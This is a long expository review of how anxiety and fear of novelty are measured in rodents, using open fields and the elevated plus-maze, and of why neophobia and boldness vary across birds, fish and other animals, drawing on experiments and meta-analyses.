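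Movement is ambiguous because a frightened animal may freeze or run about looking for a way out. In 1957 W. I. Welker found that rats moved more in a closed open field than in one with a small box they could retreat to, and he concluded that some of the extra movement was an attempt to escape. Valle, in *Free and forced exploration in rats* (1972), suspected that the rats might have moved less in the field with the box because they were exploring the box, which they had apparently never seen before.

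Valle gave 36 rats ten days to get used to a box, then tested each of them in an open field for five minutes a night on 16 nights. During the tests, twelve rats always had access to the box, twelve never did, and twelve did on some nights. The rats without the box moved more at first, but the difference disappeared after about three tests. By then the rats with the box were coming out more, and after five tests they spent about 70 to 75 percent of their time in the field.

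Valle concluded that fear suppresses movement. The rats without a box moved more on the second night than on the first, which counts against escape as their main reason for moving, because a search for an exit should have become less urgent as they got used to the field. However, some of them could have been searching for an exit while fear kept others still. The result also shows how much a refuge matters, since on the first few nights a rat that stayed in its box and a rat without one could have been equally afraid but scored very differently.

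### The elevated plus-maze

The elevated plus-maze has four arms in the shape of a plus sign. In the version for rats in *Effects of caffeine or RX821002 in rats*, each arm is 50 cm long and 10 cm wide, and the maze stands 80 cm above the floor. Two opposite arms have walls 40 cm high, and the other two, the open arms, have only a low rim. In *To Approach or Avoid*, La-Vu, Tobias and colleagues (2020) explain the usual reasoning that a rodent wants to explore new places but also to avoid danger. On that reasoning, an animal that spends more time in the open arms is less anxious. The test thus assumes something like Montgomery's theory.

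The main scores are the percentage of arm entries that are into open arms and the percentage of time spent there. Ennaceur and Chazot (2016), in *Preclinical animal anxiety research*, point out that researchers calculate the second score in two ways. If a rat spends 60 seconds in the open arms, 120 in the enclosed arms and 120 in the centre, its score is 20 percent when time in the centre is counted and 33 percent when it is left out.

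One group of mice can also seem slightly bolder than another when judged by entries into the open arms, but far more timid when judged by time spent there. In results that Ennaceur and Chazot collected from different laboratories, a group of C57BL/6J mice made 39 percent of its entries into the open arms but spent only 1 percent of the time there. A group of DBA/2 mice made 32 percent of its entries into the open arms and spent 66 percent of the time there.

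Sharon Pellow and colleagues published the most influential validation of the elevated plus-maze in 1985. Their rats entered the open arms less often than the enclosed ones. Rats confined to the open arms showed more signs of anxiety, and had more of the stress hormone corticosterone in their blood, than rats confined to the enclosed arms. Chlordiazepoxide and diazepam, which reduce anxiety in people, increased the time rats spent in the open arms, while caffeine and other drugs that can cause anxiety reduced it. Antidepressants and antipsychotics had no specific effect.

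The confinement experiment gives good evidence that the open arms are more stressful than the closed arms, however curious an animal is, because the rats did not choose where to be. It doesn't show that individual differences in open-arm time always reflect differences in fear.

Some researchers have used factor analysis, a statistical method for grouping scores that rise and fall together, to separate anxiety from activity. In 1987, Richard Lister tested mice in a holeboard (an arena with holes they can poke their heads into) and then in a plus-maze. He found three independent factors, which he interpreted as anxiety, directed exploration and locomotion. This suggests that a mouse can be active without being calm, and it supports reporting total arm entries as a check on activity. But factor analysis only groups the scores, so Lister had to decide what each group represented, and the scores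 he attributed to anxiety could also reflect a preference for enclosed spaces.

### A second visit to the maze

Rodents enter open arms less on a second visit, whereas they should enter them more if the arms frightened them because they were unfamiliar. Ennaceur and Chazot cite studies in which avoidance began to grow by the second minute of the first test and was stronger in later tests. Drugs such as diazepam also lost much or all of their effect after a single earlier visit, even one without the drug. Researchers call this one-trial tolerance.

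In 1993 Sandra File and colleagues found that scores from the first and second visits to the elevated plus-maze belonged to different factors, and suggested that the second visit produces a different form of fear, perhaps a learned phobia. Roy and colleagues found evidence against this in *Free versus forced exposure to an elevated plus-maze*, which compared rats in the standard test with rats that could explore the maze freely. The rats avoided the open arms from the start, so they hadn't learned to do so during the first visit. Free exploration also partly reduced one-trial tolerance.

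Roy and colleagues favour the explanation that the rats learn the layout. Once a rat knows that an open arm leads nowhere, it has little reason to enter. Suppose curiosity about the open arm is 6 on the first visit and 2 on the second, while fear is 8 both times. A drug that halves fear to 4 would leave curiosity stronger than fear on the first visit but weaker on the second. The test would therefore show the drug's effect only on the first visit, even though the drug reduced fear equally on both.

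The one-motive theory can also explain the second visit, since a rat whose fear has become very low should stop exploring, so the decline in open-arm entries doesn't settle the dispute between the theories. But the decline does show that a drug's failure on a second visit is poor evidence that it has stopped reducing anxiety.

### Exploring or looking for a way out

Ennaceur (2014), in *Tests of unconditioned anxiety*, argued that the open field, the plus-maze and the light-dark box (where an animal chooses between a lit and a dark compartment) do not separate anxiety from ordinary avoidance or a natural preference. A rat that stays in an enclosed arm of the plus-maze might be hiding in fear, or it might feel safe and have no wish to leave. Similarly, a person who stays indoors to avoid a fierce dog may feel relaxed there.

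With Chazot, he added that nobody has shown that the animals want to visit the open areas. The experimenter puts them in the apparatus, so a visit to an open arm may be an attempt to escape it. Roy and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about some open-arm entries in their standard test. Those entries would count as signs of low anxiety even though the rat was trying to escape the maze.

One reply is that a preference for shelter may itself be a product of fear. Pellow and colleagues support this with hormone measurements showing a difference in stress between the open and enclosed arms. But this is evidence about the arms, not about how anxious a particular animal is. A stretched posture, in which the animal leans towards an open area while keeping its hind feet back, doesn't settle what it wants either. Ennaceur and Chazot cite experiments in which diazepam increased open-arm entries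 without changing how often animals stretched.

Their alternative is a maze of nine arms with no walls. Sloping bridges lead up to the arms, so a mouse on the central platform can't see what is at the far end. In a 12-minute test, most mice of the BALB/c strain entered no arms, while C57 mice averaged 12 visits. Hungry BALB/c mice needed about five sessions to make eight visits. The mice ventured out more with experience, unlike in the plus-maze.

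That makes the maze better suited to repeated testing, but the ambiguity remains. Ennaceur and Chazot say that mice try the arms because they want to escape, yet they count many visits as a sign of low anxiety. A mouse that badly wants to get out might also make many visits. When the researchers provided a refuge in earlier experiments, both timid and bold strains spent most of the time inside it.

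### Testing the tests with drugs

Validating an anxiety test with a drug assumes that the drug reduces anxiety and does little else that could affect the score. But diazepam can also sedate an animal, relax its muscles and impair its memory. Researchers who accept a test because diazepam changes the score, and then call a new drug calming because it changes the score in the same way, may also mostly find drugs that resemble diazepam.

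Rosso, Wirz and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of common mouse behavioural tests of anxiety*, reviewed 814 studies of 25 anti-anxiety compounds in mice. Only two of 17 common measures reliably detected the drugs' effects. For most drugs and measures, the effects varied considerably between studies, sometimes in direction. Healthy mice may have little anxiety for a drug to reduce, which could explain a weak average effect but not why the same drug raises a score in one study and lowers it in another.

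Rosso, Herrera and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of HARKing in mouse behavioural tests of anxiety*, examined 206 studies of diazepam. Under comparable conditions, the drug increased the number of squares mice crossed in the open field about as often as it decreased it. HARKing means forming a hypothesis after the results are known and presenting it as if it came first. The open field makes this easy, because a researcher can attribute more movement to reduced anxiety and less movement to sedation.

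Results for SSRIs, antidepressants that doctors also prescribe for anxiety, are somewhat better. *The effect of SSRIs on unconditioned anxiety*, a meta-analysis of animal experiments, found that they reduced anxiety-like behaviour in the plus-maze, with an average effect size of 0.47 (95 percent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.67). The effect was larger in stressed animals than in healthy ones. But the results varied so much (a variance of 0.71 between studies and 0.15 within them) that, if the true effects follow a bell curve, about 30 percent of them are increases in anxiety-like behaviour. The average is evidence that the plus-maze can detect the effect of these drugs, but a single experiment could easily be misleading.

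Differences between strains are no more consistent. In the results that Ennaceur and Chazot collected, BALB/cByJ mice made 68 percent of their arm entries into open arms in one laboratory, but 33 and 37 percent in two others. Some laboratories found BALB/c mice more anxious than C57BL/6 mice in the plus-maze, others found them less anxious, and others found no difference.

### Automated tracking and a place to start

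Software can reduce disagreement about what an animal did. In *More and Less Fear in Serotonin Transporter Knockout Mice* (2025), a tracking program recorded an entry to an arm of the plus-maze whenever 80 percent of the mouse's body was inside. This rule is consistent, but a mouse that leans out of an enclosed arm, inspects the open one and pulls back scores the same as a mouse that never looks. Recording the whole path of an approach and retreat, as researchers have done with mice near a new object, captures more of the conflict between curiosity and fear.

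Researchers still have to decide which animals to include. *Acute or Chronic β‐Caryophyllene Systemic Administration in Healthy Adult Male Mice* (2025) describes a test of a plant compound in a tracked version of Ennaceur's maze. The researchers excluded two treated mice for staying immobile throughout. If those mice were frozen with fear, leaving them out made the treated groups look calmer than they were.

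The starting position also matters. In *Vicarious learned helplessness* (2026), each mouse began at the centre of the plus-maze facing an open arm, and the researchers interpreted less exploration of the open arms as more anxiety. A mouse placed there might enter the open arm while looking for cover. In the serotonin experiment, mice began at the end of an enclosed arm, so they had to leave shelter to reach an open one. This is closer to free exploration, although the shelter was as unfamiliar as the rest of the maze. A familiar box like Valle's would let the animal choose whether to enter the new place.

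The serotonin experiment also included a test that offered the mice food, as the standard neophobia test does, but in an unfamiliar setting. The table shows what a researcher can reasonably infer from each design.

| Test | What the score can show | What needs other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Open field without a refuge | Activity, and preference for the walls or the centre | Whether the animal is exploring or trying to escape |
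| Open field with a familiar refuge | Willingness to leave a safe place | Whether an animal that stays inside is afraid or not curious |
| Plus-maze, first visit | Avoidance of open arms relative to enclosed ones | How anxious the animal is, and whether it wants to explore |
| Plus-maze, second visit | Whether the avoidance persists | Whether a drug still reduces fear |
| Food in an unfamiliar place | Delay in feeding, compared with a familiar place | Whether the place frightens the animal or distracts it |

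Even if the plus-maze were a sound measure of anxiety, it would not measure neophobia. Pellow and colleagues found that novelty did not contribute significantly to their rats' behaviour in the maze. A rat that avoids the open arms because they are exposed may not particularly fear a new object beside its food.

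## Why some species fear novelty more than others

The plus-maze suits rats and mice, but researchers can test almost any animal by putting a new object beside its familiar food. These tests show large differences between species, and biologists have three main explanations.

### Narrow diets, dangerous lives and long lives

The ornithologist Russell Greenberg developed the neophobia threshold hypothesis in the 1980s to explain why some birds use many foods and habitats while their close relatives use only a few. Greenberg (1990) sets out the hypothesis in *Ecological Plasticity, Neophobia, and Resource Use in Birds*. Food draws a bird towards a new feeding place and fear holds it back, so a more fearful bird tries fewer new places and ends up using fewer foods and habitats. Young birds explore freely, so a fearful species depends more on what it learned when young. Fear slows change but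 doesn't prevent it, because the fear fades as the bird keeps meeting the new thing. The hypothesis predicts that specialists are more neophobic than generalists.

According to the dangerous niche hypothesis, neophobia protects animals, so it should be strongest where new things are most likely to harm them. The hypothesis predicts that migrants are more neophobic than residents, because they pass through many places without learning the hazards of each. It can also predict that generalists are more neophobic than specialists, if a broad diet exposes an animal to more poisons or brings it into conflict with people.

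Life-history theory predicts that long-lived species take fewer risks, because they have more future breeding to lose. For example, an unknown object might offer food worth 0.05 of a breeding season and carry a 1 percent risk of death. A bird with two seasons ahead of it would lose, on average, 0.02 of a season from the risk, so it should approach. A bird with twenty seasons ahead would lose 0.2 and should stay away.

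### Greenberg's warblers and sparrows

Greenberg based his hypothesis on two warbler species that winter in Panama. Bay-breasted warblers hunt around lights, garbage cans and dog food dishes, while chestnut-sided warblers mostly eat insects on leaves. He caught young birds on their autumn migration and gave them ten objects with mealworms hidden inside. Both species approached between five and six objects on average, but the bay-breasted warblers made four feeding attempts and the chestnut-sided warblers only one.

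Because the idea had come from the warblers, Greenberg tested it on sparrows. He predicted that swamp sparrows, which live mainly in marshes, would be more neophobic than song sparrows, which live in many habitats. At a feeder in a Virginia marsh, a ring of new objects cut visits by swamp sparrows from 168 to 55, but visits by song sparrows only from 177 to 156. In cages, swamp sparrows took an average of 420 seconds to feed beside six different objects, compared with 130 seconds for song sparrows, although swamp sparrows were faster to feed at a plain dish.

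The sparrows behaved as Greenberg predicted, but a comparison of two species is weak evidence about specialists in general. Even if specialisation were unrelated to fear, the specialist would be the more fearful species in about half of such comparisons.

### The ManyBirds comparison

Miller and colleagues compared 136 species from 25 orders, or major groups, of birds. They worked through ManyBirds, a network whose first study involved 129 collaborators in 24 countries. Each new object was a third to half the size of the bird, combined the same four colours, and had no parts that looked like eyes, which might have made a bird take it for a predator. Some birds took the test two or three times, about two weeks apart. In the first round, 65 percent of birds touched the food beside the object, so the delays recorded for the rest, about a third, are only lower bounds.

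Repeatability is the share of variation in a behaviour that is due to lasting differences between individuals or groups. For feeding times with the object present, it was 0.52 for individuals and 0.50 for species. Some of this consistency has nothing to do with novelty, because birds were also consistent at the plain dish (0.43 for individuals and 0.33 for species). For the difference between feeding times with the object and at the plain dish, repeatability for species was 0.39. The rounds were also too close together to show whether a bird stays neophobic for years.

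Specialist feeders were more neophobic, as Greenberg's hypothesis predicts. Miller and colleagues scored each species from 1 to 7 by the number of food categories it eats. Each extra category reduced the delay caused by the object by about 62 seconds (95 percent interval 13 to 109). A species that eats one kind of food would hesitate about four minutes longer than one that eats five. Only three species scored above 5, and two were highly neophobic, so the trend may not hold for the broadest diets.

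Migrants were also more neophobic, as the dangerous niche hypothesis predicts. The object delayed them 136 seconds longer than it delayed nonmigratory species, but the interval runs from 6 to 275 seconds, so the true difference could be tiny. In the raw times, migrants took about 104 seconds longer to feed even from the plain dish, and the object widened this gap by a further 45 seconds, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.086). Some of migrants' apparent fear of novelty may therefore be general hesitation about feeding.

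The results for other traits were weaker.

| Trait | Expected to be more neophobic | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Territory | Species that hold a territory all year | Supported only in raw times, without domesticated species |
| Habitat structure | Species of open, simple habitats | Supported only in raw times |
| Number of habitats | Species that use few habitats | Unclear |
| Domestication | Wild species | Unclear |
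| Use of human settlements | Species that avoid them | No significant effect |
| Body mass | Small species (more predators) or large ones (longer lives) | No significant effect |
| Company during the test | Birds tested alone | Opposite result in raw times |

Two results are unclear because the paper's description seems inconsistent with its published model. Miller and colleagues write that, in the raw times, species that use few habitats were more neophobic, as were wild species. In their model, however, the object's effect grew by about 12 seconds with each additional habitat, and apparently by 125 seconds for domesticated birds. In the analysis of difference scores, the effect of domestication was 12 seconds, with an interval from −207 to 231, and only seven of the lineages were domesticated, so that analysis does not resolve the inconsistency for domestication.

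The prediction about human settlements failed even though 63 percent of the species use them. Body mass is a poor test of life-history theory because large birds tend to live longer and have fewer predators, and the two effects could cancel out. Birds tested in company were slower rather than faster to feed beside the object, perhaps because each waited for another to take the risk, or because dominant birds kept the rest away.

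### Crows, parrots and blackbirds

An earlier study of the crow family, *Socio-ecological correlates of neophobia in corvids* (Miller, Lambert and colleagues, 2022), did find less fear of new objects in species that use urban habitats. It tested 241 birds of ten species and examined seven traits. Three of the other six traits also went with less fear of new objects: living in family groups, forming large flocks, and specialising in hiding large amounts of one food for later. But when the researchers put coloured jelly beside the familiar food instead of an object, species that form small flocks were less neophobic than those that form large ones.

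With only ten species, it is hard to tell the effects of such traits apart. The study found an effect of food-hiding but none of belonging to the genus *Corvus*, which includes the crows and ravens. Yet all five *Corvus* species are moderate hoarders and four of the other five are specialised ones, so only the azure-winged magpie helps to separate the two traits. Most species were also tested at only one laboratory each, so a difference between laboratories could look like a difference between species. Pinyon jays, one of three species tested at two laboratories, behaved differently in each.

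A study of 61 parrot species covered more variety but tested few birds of each, with a median of 2.5. Parrots that eat insects were more neophobic than those that eat plants. The researchers suggested that this is because insects are more often toxic, which would fit the dangerous niche hypothesis. Mettke-Hofmann, Wink and colleagues linked staying in one area and eating a wide range of foods to more exploration of new spaces in parrots (*Residency and a broad feeding spectrum are related to extensive spatial exploration*, 2012). That agrees with the direction of the ManyBirds results but is only indirect support, because house sparrows that fear new objects do not necessarily fear new places.

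The strongest evidence that migrants fear novelty more than residents comes from wild birds. In *Migratory New World Blackbirds (Icterids) Are More Neophobic*, Mettke-Hofmann, Winkler and colleagues (2013) set up feeding plots for eight populations of six blackbird species in California and Mississippi. They watched each plot for an hour, put four identical new objects around it for the next hour, and then removed them for a third. With the objects in place, the number of migrants feeding fell to less than 10 percent of its earlier level, while the number of residents fell by no more than about half. The difference also appeared within a species, as migratory Brewer's blackbirds were more neophobic than resident ones.

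However, both fully resident populations were in California and both fully migratory ones were in Mississippi, so something else about the two regions could explain part of the difference. When the researchers analysed only the Mississippi birds, some of which belonged to mixed populations of residents and migrants, migration still predicted how much their feeding time fell, but its link with the number of birds feeding fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.067).

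Blackbirds with broader diets were more neophobic, the opposite of the ManyBirds result. The ManyBirds evidence on diet is stronger because it covers many more species. In the blackbird study, the species with the broadest diet, the rusty blackbird, was also fully migratory, and eight populations are too few to reliably separate the effects of diet and migration.

### Whether fear keeps the diet narrow

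Even a reliable link between specialisation and fear would not show that fear causes specialisation. A narrow diet could instead favour fear, because a specialist misses less food by avoiding new things. Suppose that avoiding new things spares any bird 3 units of harm a year, but makes a generalist miss 10 units of food and a specialist only 1. Fear then leaves the generalist 7 units worse off and the specialist 2 units better off, so natural selection would favour fear only in the specialist. A third possibility is that specialists are warier as adults because they meet less variety when they are young.

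Greenberg's own later experiment counts against the first explanation. According to *Relationships between juvenile object exploration and ecological specialisation in songbirds*, he raised song and swamp sparrows by hand under identical conditions. The young of both species explored an equally wide range of objects, but as adults the song sparrows were much more neophobic, the reverse of what he had found in wild-caught birds. He concluded that the difference in the wild may result from the birds' experience, rather than being an inherited cause of their way of life. He acknowledged that laboratory rearing might have distorted the result, and suggested swapping young between the two species' nests as a better test.

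Some specialists seem to start with an inborn preference. In winter, adult worm-eating warblers search for insects in dead, curled leaves. Greenberg found that hand-raised fledglings explored such leaves more than other objects, and birds raised apart ranked the objects almost identically (a correlation of 0.92). In the Carolina chickadee, a generalist, groups raised apart agreed much less (0.42). The warbler's specialisation therefore begins before adult fear could have shaped it, though fear might still discourage adults from adding new feeding places.

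The hypothesis also assumes that birds explore when young and become wary later. Ravens and carrion crows become more neophobic between the juvenile and sub-adult stages, but *Development of cognition in corvids* reports that juvenile ʻalalā, or Hawaiian crows, are more neophobic than adults.

Shared ancestry complicates comparisons between species. A dozen fearful specialists that all descend from one fearful specialist provide much less evidence than a dozen species that became fearful independently. Miller and colleagues used a family tree of birds to allow for this in the ManyBirds analysis, and Mettke-Hofmann and colleagues found that a similar adjustment barely changed their blackbird results. Ancestry alone is therefore unlikely to explain the links with diet and migration, but the adjustment cannot show whether fear or diet changed first.

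The use of captive birds both strengthens and weakens the argument. ManyBirds tested 123 of its 136 species in captivity and scored each by the diet of its wild relatives. Zoo-born birds have not grown up as wild specialists do, so differences that persist among them are more likely to be inherited. But the researchers did not know how 694 of the birds had grown up. Captivity can also change caution quickly. *Tradeoffs in behavior, and plasticity*, from 10,000 Birds, describes research by Martina Carrete and José Tella in which escaped pet birds were bad at avoiding predators after only one generation of captive breeding. If captivity affects some species more than others, it could create differences that don't exist in the wild.

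An experiment could test whether fear of novelty causes narrow diets or results from them by reducing that fear in some adult birds, for example through frequent harmless encounters with new objects. If fear keeps diets narrow, those birds should start eating more kinds of food than untreated birds of the same species.

### The neophobic generalist

The brown rat eats almost anything but has a reputation for fearing new things. Mettke-Hofmann and colleagues list it with ravens and house sparrows as neophobic generalists that people have persecuted. These species suggest that a broad diet is not enough to make an animal bold, though a few exceptions do not refute the ManyBirds result, which describes an average trend.

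Rats' wariness of new food is disputed, but wild populations differ in how much they fear new objects. These differences favour danger over diet as an explanation, since rats have broad diets in most places.

Researchers can use persecution to explain away any exception if they bring it in only when a generalist turns out to be fearful. The blackbird researchers avoided this by stating in advance that they expected habitat generalists to be more neophobic, because people had persecuted these birds more than blackbirds that use few habitats. Instead, neophobia was related to diet breadth, which had no link with persecution. The researchers suggested that eating a varied diet may itself require caution.

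### Islands without predators

Comparisons between species with different ways of life don't control for many other differences. Islands come closer to an experiment on the effect of danger, because many have few or no predators. Charles Darwin used the term "island tameness" for the weaker defences of island animals. *From tameness to wariness* explains that prey animals can lose feeding and mating opportunities by being on guard, so defences should decline where those losses outweigh the protection.

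Evidence from islands broadly fits the idea that animals with fewer predators are less wary. *How to behave when marooned*, a review of island behaviour, reports that chipmunks on an island in Lake Michigan were less vigilant than mainland ones, and camera traps confirmed that the island had fewer predators. It also reports that 14 species of kangaroos and their relatives were less wary on islands and spent more time feeding. In *What Need for Speed?*, lizards sprinted slowest on islands with no predators, faster where the only predators were not mammals, and fastest where there were predatory mammals. Animals may therefore keep some of their defences when only some of the danger is removed. There are exceptions, such as the unusually defensive island rattlesnakes in *Paradoxical Exception to Island Tameness*.

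Tameness towards predators differs from a lack of neophobia, and there is less evidence on responses to novelty. Mettke-Hofmann (1999), in *Niche expansion and exploratory behaviour on islands*, reports that scrub jays on Santa Cruz Island came closer to the source of a strange noise than jays in mainland California. In the study of 61 parrot species, island parrots were quicker to investigate a wooden ring in their aviary. No food lay beside the ring, so that test measured curiosity more than fear. Mettke-Hofmann points out that exploring may also be more beneficial on islands, where food sometimes runs short and fewer competitors can take what an animal finds. Among ten species in the crow family, island species were no less neophobic than mainland ones, and the ʻalalā was among the most neophobic, but only two of the ten came from islands.

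Island animals could be tame because they have never met a predator or because they have inherited weaker defences. House mice on Gough Island, in the South Atlantic, show inherited changes in behaviour, but *Genetics of behavioural evolution in giant mice from Gough Island* notes that few studies have demonstrated such changes in island animals. The difference matters when people bring in cats or rats, because an animal may learn caution within its lifetime, but inherited tameness can take generations to change. An estimated 95 percent of bird and mammal extinctions since 1500 have been on islands, largely because the animals there are so vulnerable to introduced predators and human hunters.

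## Boldness, shyness and the inspection of predators

Members of the same species in the same place also differ in how much danger they accept. Boldness is an individual's stable tendency to take risks, compared with others of its species, and shy animals have little of it. If one level of boldness were best, natural selection should gradually remove the others, yet biologists keep finding bold and shy animals together.

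### Telling boldness from similar traits

A fish that swims straight up to a strange object may be bold, but it may also be restless or not see the object as a threat. Smith and Blumstein (2010), in *Behavioral types as predictors of survival in Trinidadian guppies*, tried to measure such traits separately in 60 male guppies. They measured activity in an empty tank, sociability with a video of a female, exploration with a bright pink soap dish, and boldness with a life-size model of a blue acara, a fish that eats guppies.

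Guppies that readily approached the model predator also tended to approach the soap dish and to swim more in the empty tank, but the correlations were only 0.27 and 0.26. Each fish took each test once, and behaviour varies from day to day, so the true correlations may be stronger. Even so, a guppy's response to a new object would be a poor way to predict whether it takes risks with predators.

Not all researchers follow this distinction. Some test boldness with a new object, which makes low neophobia a kind of boldness by definition. Others time how soon a bird resumes feeding after a disturbance. Two experiments on "boldness" may therefore concern different traits.

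Aggression, the readiness to fight members of one's own species, often goes with boldness but is a separate trait. Alison Bell and Andrew Sih reported in 2007 that a group of sticklebacks showed no link between the two until the researchers exposed the fish to a predator.

### Why both types survive

A bold animal can feed or court while a shy one hides, so it may breed more but die sooner. Suppose a bold fish leaves 3 young a year and has a 50 percent chance of surviving to the next year, while a shy fish leaves 1.5 young and has a 75 percent chance. Both leave 6 young on average over their lives. But an exact tie is unlikely to last, so a trade-off preserves both types only if something favors the rarer one.

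Guppies show some signs of this trade-off. *Bolder guppies do not have more mating partners, yet sire more offspring* states its main result in its title, and *The bold and the sperm* suggests that this is because bolder males carry more sperm. However, *Age-related changes and selective disappearance shape variation in bold-shy continuum in guppies* reports that bolder fish were less likely to survive, although the evidence was borderline.

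Changing conditions may also preserve both types. In 2004 Niels Dingemanse and colleagues reported on wild great tits they had scored by how quickly each explored a strange room. Quick explorers survived better than slow ones in some years and worse in others, and the effect was always opposite in males and females. The reversals coincided with changes in the crop of beech nuts, an important winter food according to *Continent‐Wide Drivers of Spatial Synchrony in Breeding Demographic Structure*. The study covered only a few winters, so other differences between the years could have caused the reversals.

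*Does fluctuating selection maintain variation in nest defense behavior* explains that reversals can maintain both types only if the types do equally well on average. If quick explorers did better in nine years out of ten, they would probably still take over.

Conditions also vary from place to place. *Personality variation in a marine snail and heterogeneous selection in natural populations* found that the relationship between behaviour and survival differed most between mainland sites with many predators and island sites with few. Animals moving between such places could keep several behavioural types in the population.

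### More future to lose

These accounts do not explain why an animal that is bold with predators should also be bold with rivals. Wolf, van Doorn and colleagues (2007), in *Life-history trade-offs favour the evolution of animal personalities*, proposed that boldness in both cases depends on how much the animal stands to lose. This extends the life-history argument about long-lived species to individuals within a species, so an animal that expects to have many more young should be more careful in every kind of danger.

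Animals in their model live for two years and can breed at the end of each. They differ in how thoroughly they explore, which the model represents by a number *x* from 0 to 1. Thorough exploration makes it likelier that the animal will have a high-quality resource in the second year, but less likely that it will breed in the first:

chance of breeding in year 1 = (1 − *x*)^β, where β is greater than 1

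chance of a high-quality resource in year 2 = *x*

Each resource also becomes less valuable as more animals compete for it:

young produced = *f* / (1 + α*N*)

Here *f* is the resource's value without competition, *N* is the number of animals using it, and α is the strength of competition. In an example with 150 animals and α = 0.01, *f* is 3 for the high-quality resource and 2 for the low-quality one. A superficial explorer (*x* = 0) breeds twice on the low-quality resource, and a thorough one (*x* = 1) breeds once on the high-quality resource.

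| Thorough explorers | Superficial explorers | Young per thorough explorer | Young per superficial explorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 130 | 2.50 | 1.74 |
| 50 | 100 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 80 | 70 | 1.67 | 2.35 |

Both types persist because each does better when it is rare. If β is 2 and the population is at the balance point in the middle row, an animal with *x* = 0.5 leaves 1.75 young, fewer than either type. If β were 0.5, the same animal would leave 2.21 and the population would not divide into extremes. The split therefore depends on even a little exploration greatly reducing the chance of breeding early.

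Now suppose that, between the two years, an animal can feed near a predator. The food adds 0.15 to its expected number of young, but feeding there carries a 10 percent chance of death. At the balance point, a superficial explorer expects 1 more young in its second year, so the risk reduces that expectation by 0.1 and feeding is worthwhile. A thorough explorer expects 2, so the risk reduces that expectation by 0.2 and it should stay away. The same reasoning applies to a dangerous fight.

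Wolf and colleagues simulated the evolution of animals that could be bold with predators but timid with rivals, or the reverse. Superficial explorers still evolved to be bold and aggressive, and thorough explorers to be shy and peaceful. When many genes influenced each trait, the animals varied continuously, and the correlation between boldness and aggression averaged 0.65.

Thorough exploration goes with shyness in this model, but the guppies that explored the soap dish most tended to be bold. These results don't necessarily conflict, because exploration in the model is slow and helps an animal get food the next year, while the guppy test measured how quickly, closely and often a fish approached an object.

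McElreath, Luttbeg and colleagues (2007) raised an objection that matters for longer-lived animals. A bold animal that prospers has more to lose, so it should become more cautious, while a shy animal that falls behind should become bolder. The differences between them would then disappear over time. They could last if success made risks less dangerous, for example if well-fed animals escaped more easily. Wolf and Weissing (2007), in *Life-history variation and the evolution of animal personalities*, do not expect one explanation to cover every case.

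The two mechanisms suggest different lifespans for bold animals. Animals that are bold because they have little future to lose should tend to die younger than shy ones, while animals that are bold because they are strong may live longer.

### Whether boldness shortens life

The two main reviews of the evidence seem to disagree. *Fitness consequences of personality* (Smith and Blumstein, 2008) combined published studies and found that bolder animals bred more, especially males, but survived less well. More exploratory animals survived better. The link between boldness and breeding appeared only in captive animals, so the review did not show both sides of the trade-off between breeding and survival in the wild.

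Moiron, Laskowski and Niemelä (2020), in *Individual differences in behaviour explain variation in survival*, found no general tendency for risk-takers to die sooner. They analysed 125 correlations from 24 species, scoring each so that a positive value meant risk-takers lived longer.

| Setting | Average correlation | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | 0.07 | −0.11 to 0.20 |
| Wild | 0.16 | 0.02 to 0.31 |
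| Laboratory | −0.04 | −0.28 to 0.26 |

Moiron and colleagues say that their results are not comparable with the earlier ones, because the 2008 review did not separate lasting differences between individuals from passing changes in each individual's behaviour. They asked researchers for their original data and separated the two. This was an improvement, but it cannot easily explain why a negative relationship disappeared. An animal dies only once, so survival has no passing changes, and their equations then simplify to:

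correlation from single tests = correlation for lasting differences × √repeatability

If repeatability is 0.25, a true correlation of −0.30 would appear as −0.15 in single tests. The correlation weakens but does not change direction, provided that an animal's passing mood during the test is unrelated to how long it lives.

The results more likely differ because the reviews grouped behaviours differently. Moiron and colleagues counted boldness, activity, exploration and aggression all as risky behaviour. Smith and Blumstein analysed boldness and exploration separately and found that boldness lowered survival while exploration raised it. A real effect of boldness could therefore have cancelled out in Moiron and colleagues' later average. The reviews also drew on different sets of studies.

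The contrast between wild and captive animals has several possible causes too. Almost all the wild studies involved birds or small mammals, while almost all the laboratory ones involved invertebrates. Moiron and colleagues doubt that this explains the contrast, because ancestry accounted for little of the variation in their results. They think a more important cause is that laboratory animals have plenty of food and no predators, so boldness brings neither its usual benefits nor its usual dangers. They also left out field studies in which bold animals might have seemed to live longer only because researchers found them more easily.

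Even if bold wild animals live longer, boldness may still be dangerous for each of them. Suppose a strong bird has a 20 percent chance of dying each year if it is shy and 25 percent if it is bold, while a weak bird has a 40 percent chance if shy and 50 percent if bold. If all the strong birds are bold and all the weak ones shy, 25 percent of bold birds die each year compared with 40 percent of shy ones, although boldness raises every bird's risk. Moiron and colleagues similarly suggest that wild risk-takers may live longer because they get more food and are in better condition.

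Individual studies will often miss such effects. In the 2020 analysis, behaviour explained about 4.4 percent of the variation in survival (a correlation of 0.21). A study would need about 175 animals for an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of that size. Mathot, Arteaga-Torres and Wijmenga (2022), in *Individual risk-taking behaviour in black-capped chickadees*, found no link between risk-taking and annual survival in wild birds, and suggested that several effects may roughly cancel out. *Fitness, risk taking, and spatial behavior covary with boldness* found no difference in survival between bold and shy voles, but the voles lived in enclosures that kept out ground predators.

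### Fish that approach their enemies

Some prey deliberately approach a predator, a behaviour called predator inspection. In fish, one or a few members of a shoal typically swim towards the predator for a second or two and then return. An inspector that finds that the predator is not hunting can go back to feeding sooner.

Anne Magurran and colleagues have described how guppies from streams with many predators inspect predators more, even though they are shyer in several ways, such as taking longer to recover from an alarm. Inspection is therefore not simply a sign of boldness. Fish that live among predators presumably have more reason to find out what each one is about to do.

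Two experiments on guppies had opposite results on whether inspecting a predator is dangerous. In 1992 Lee Dugatkin classed guppies as bold, ordinary or timid by how readily they inspected a predator, then left guppies of each kind in a tank with a smallmouth bass. After 60 hours, 40 percent of the timid fish and 15 percent of the ordinary ones were still alive, but none of the bold ones were. In 1995 Jean-Guy Godin and S. A. Davis reported that blue acaras were less likely to attack and kill guppies that approached them than guppies that did not.

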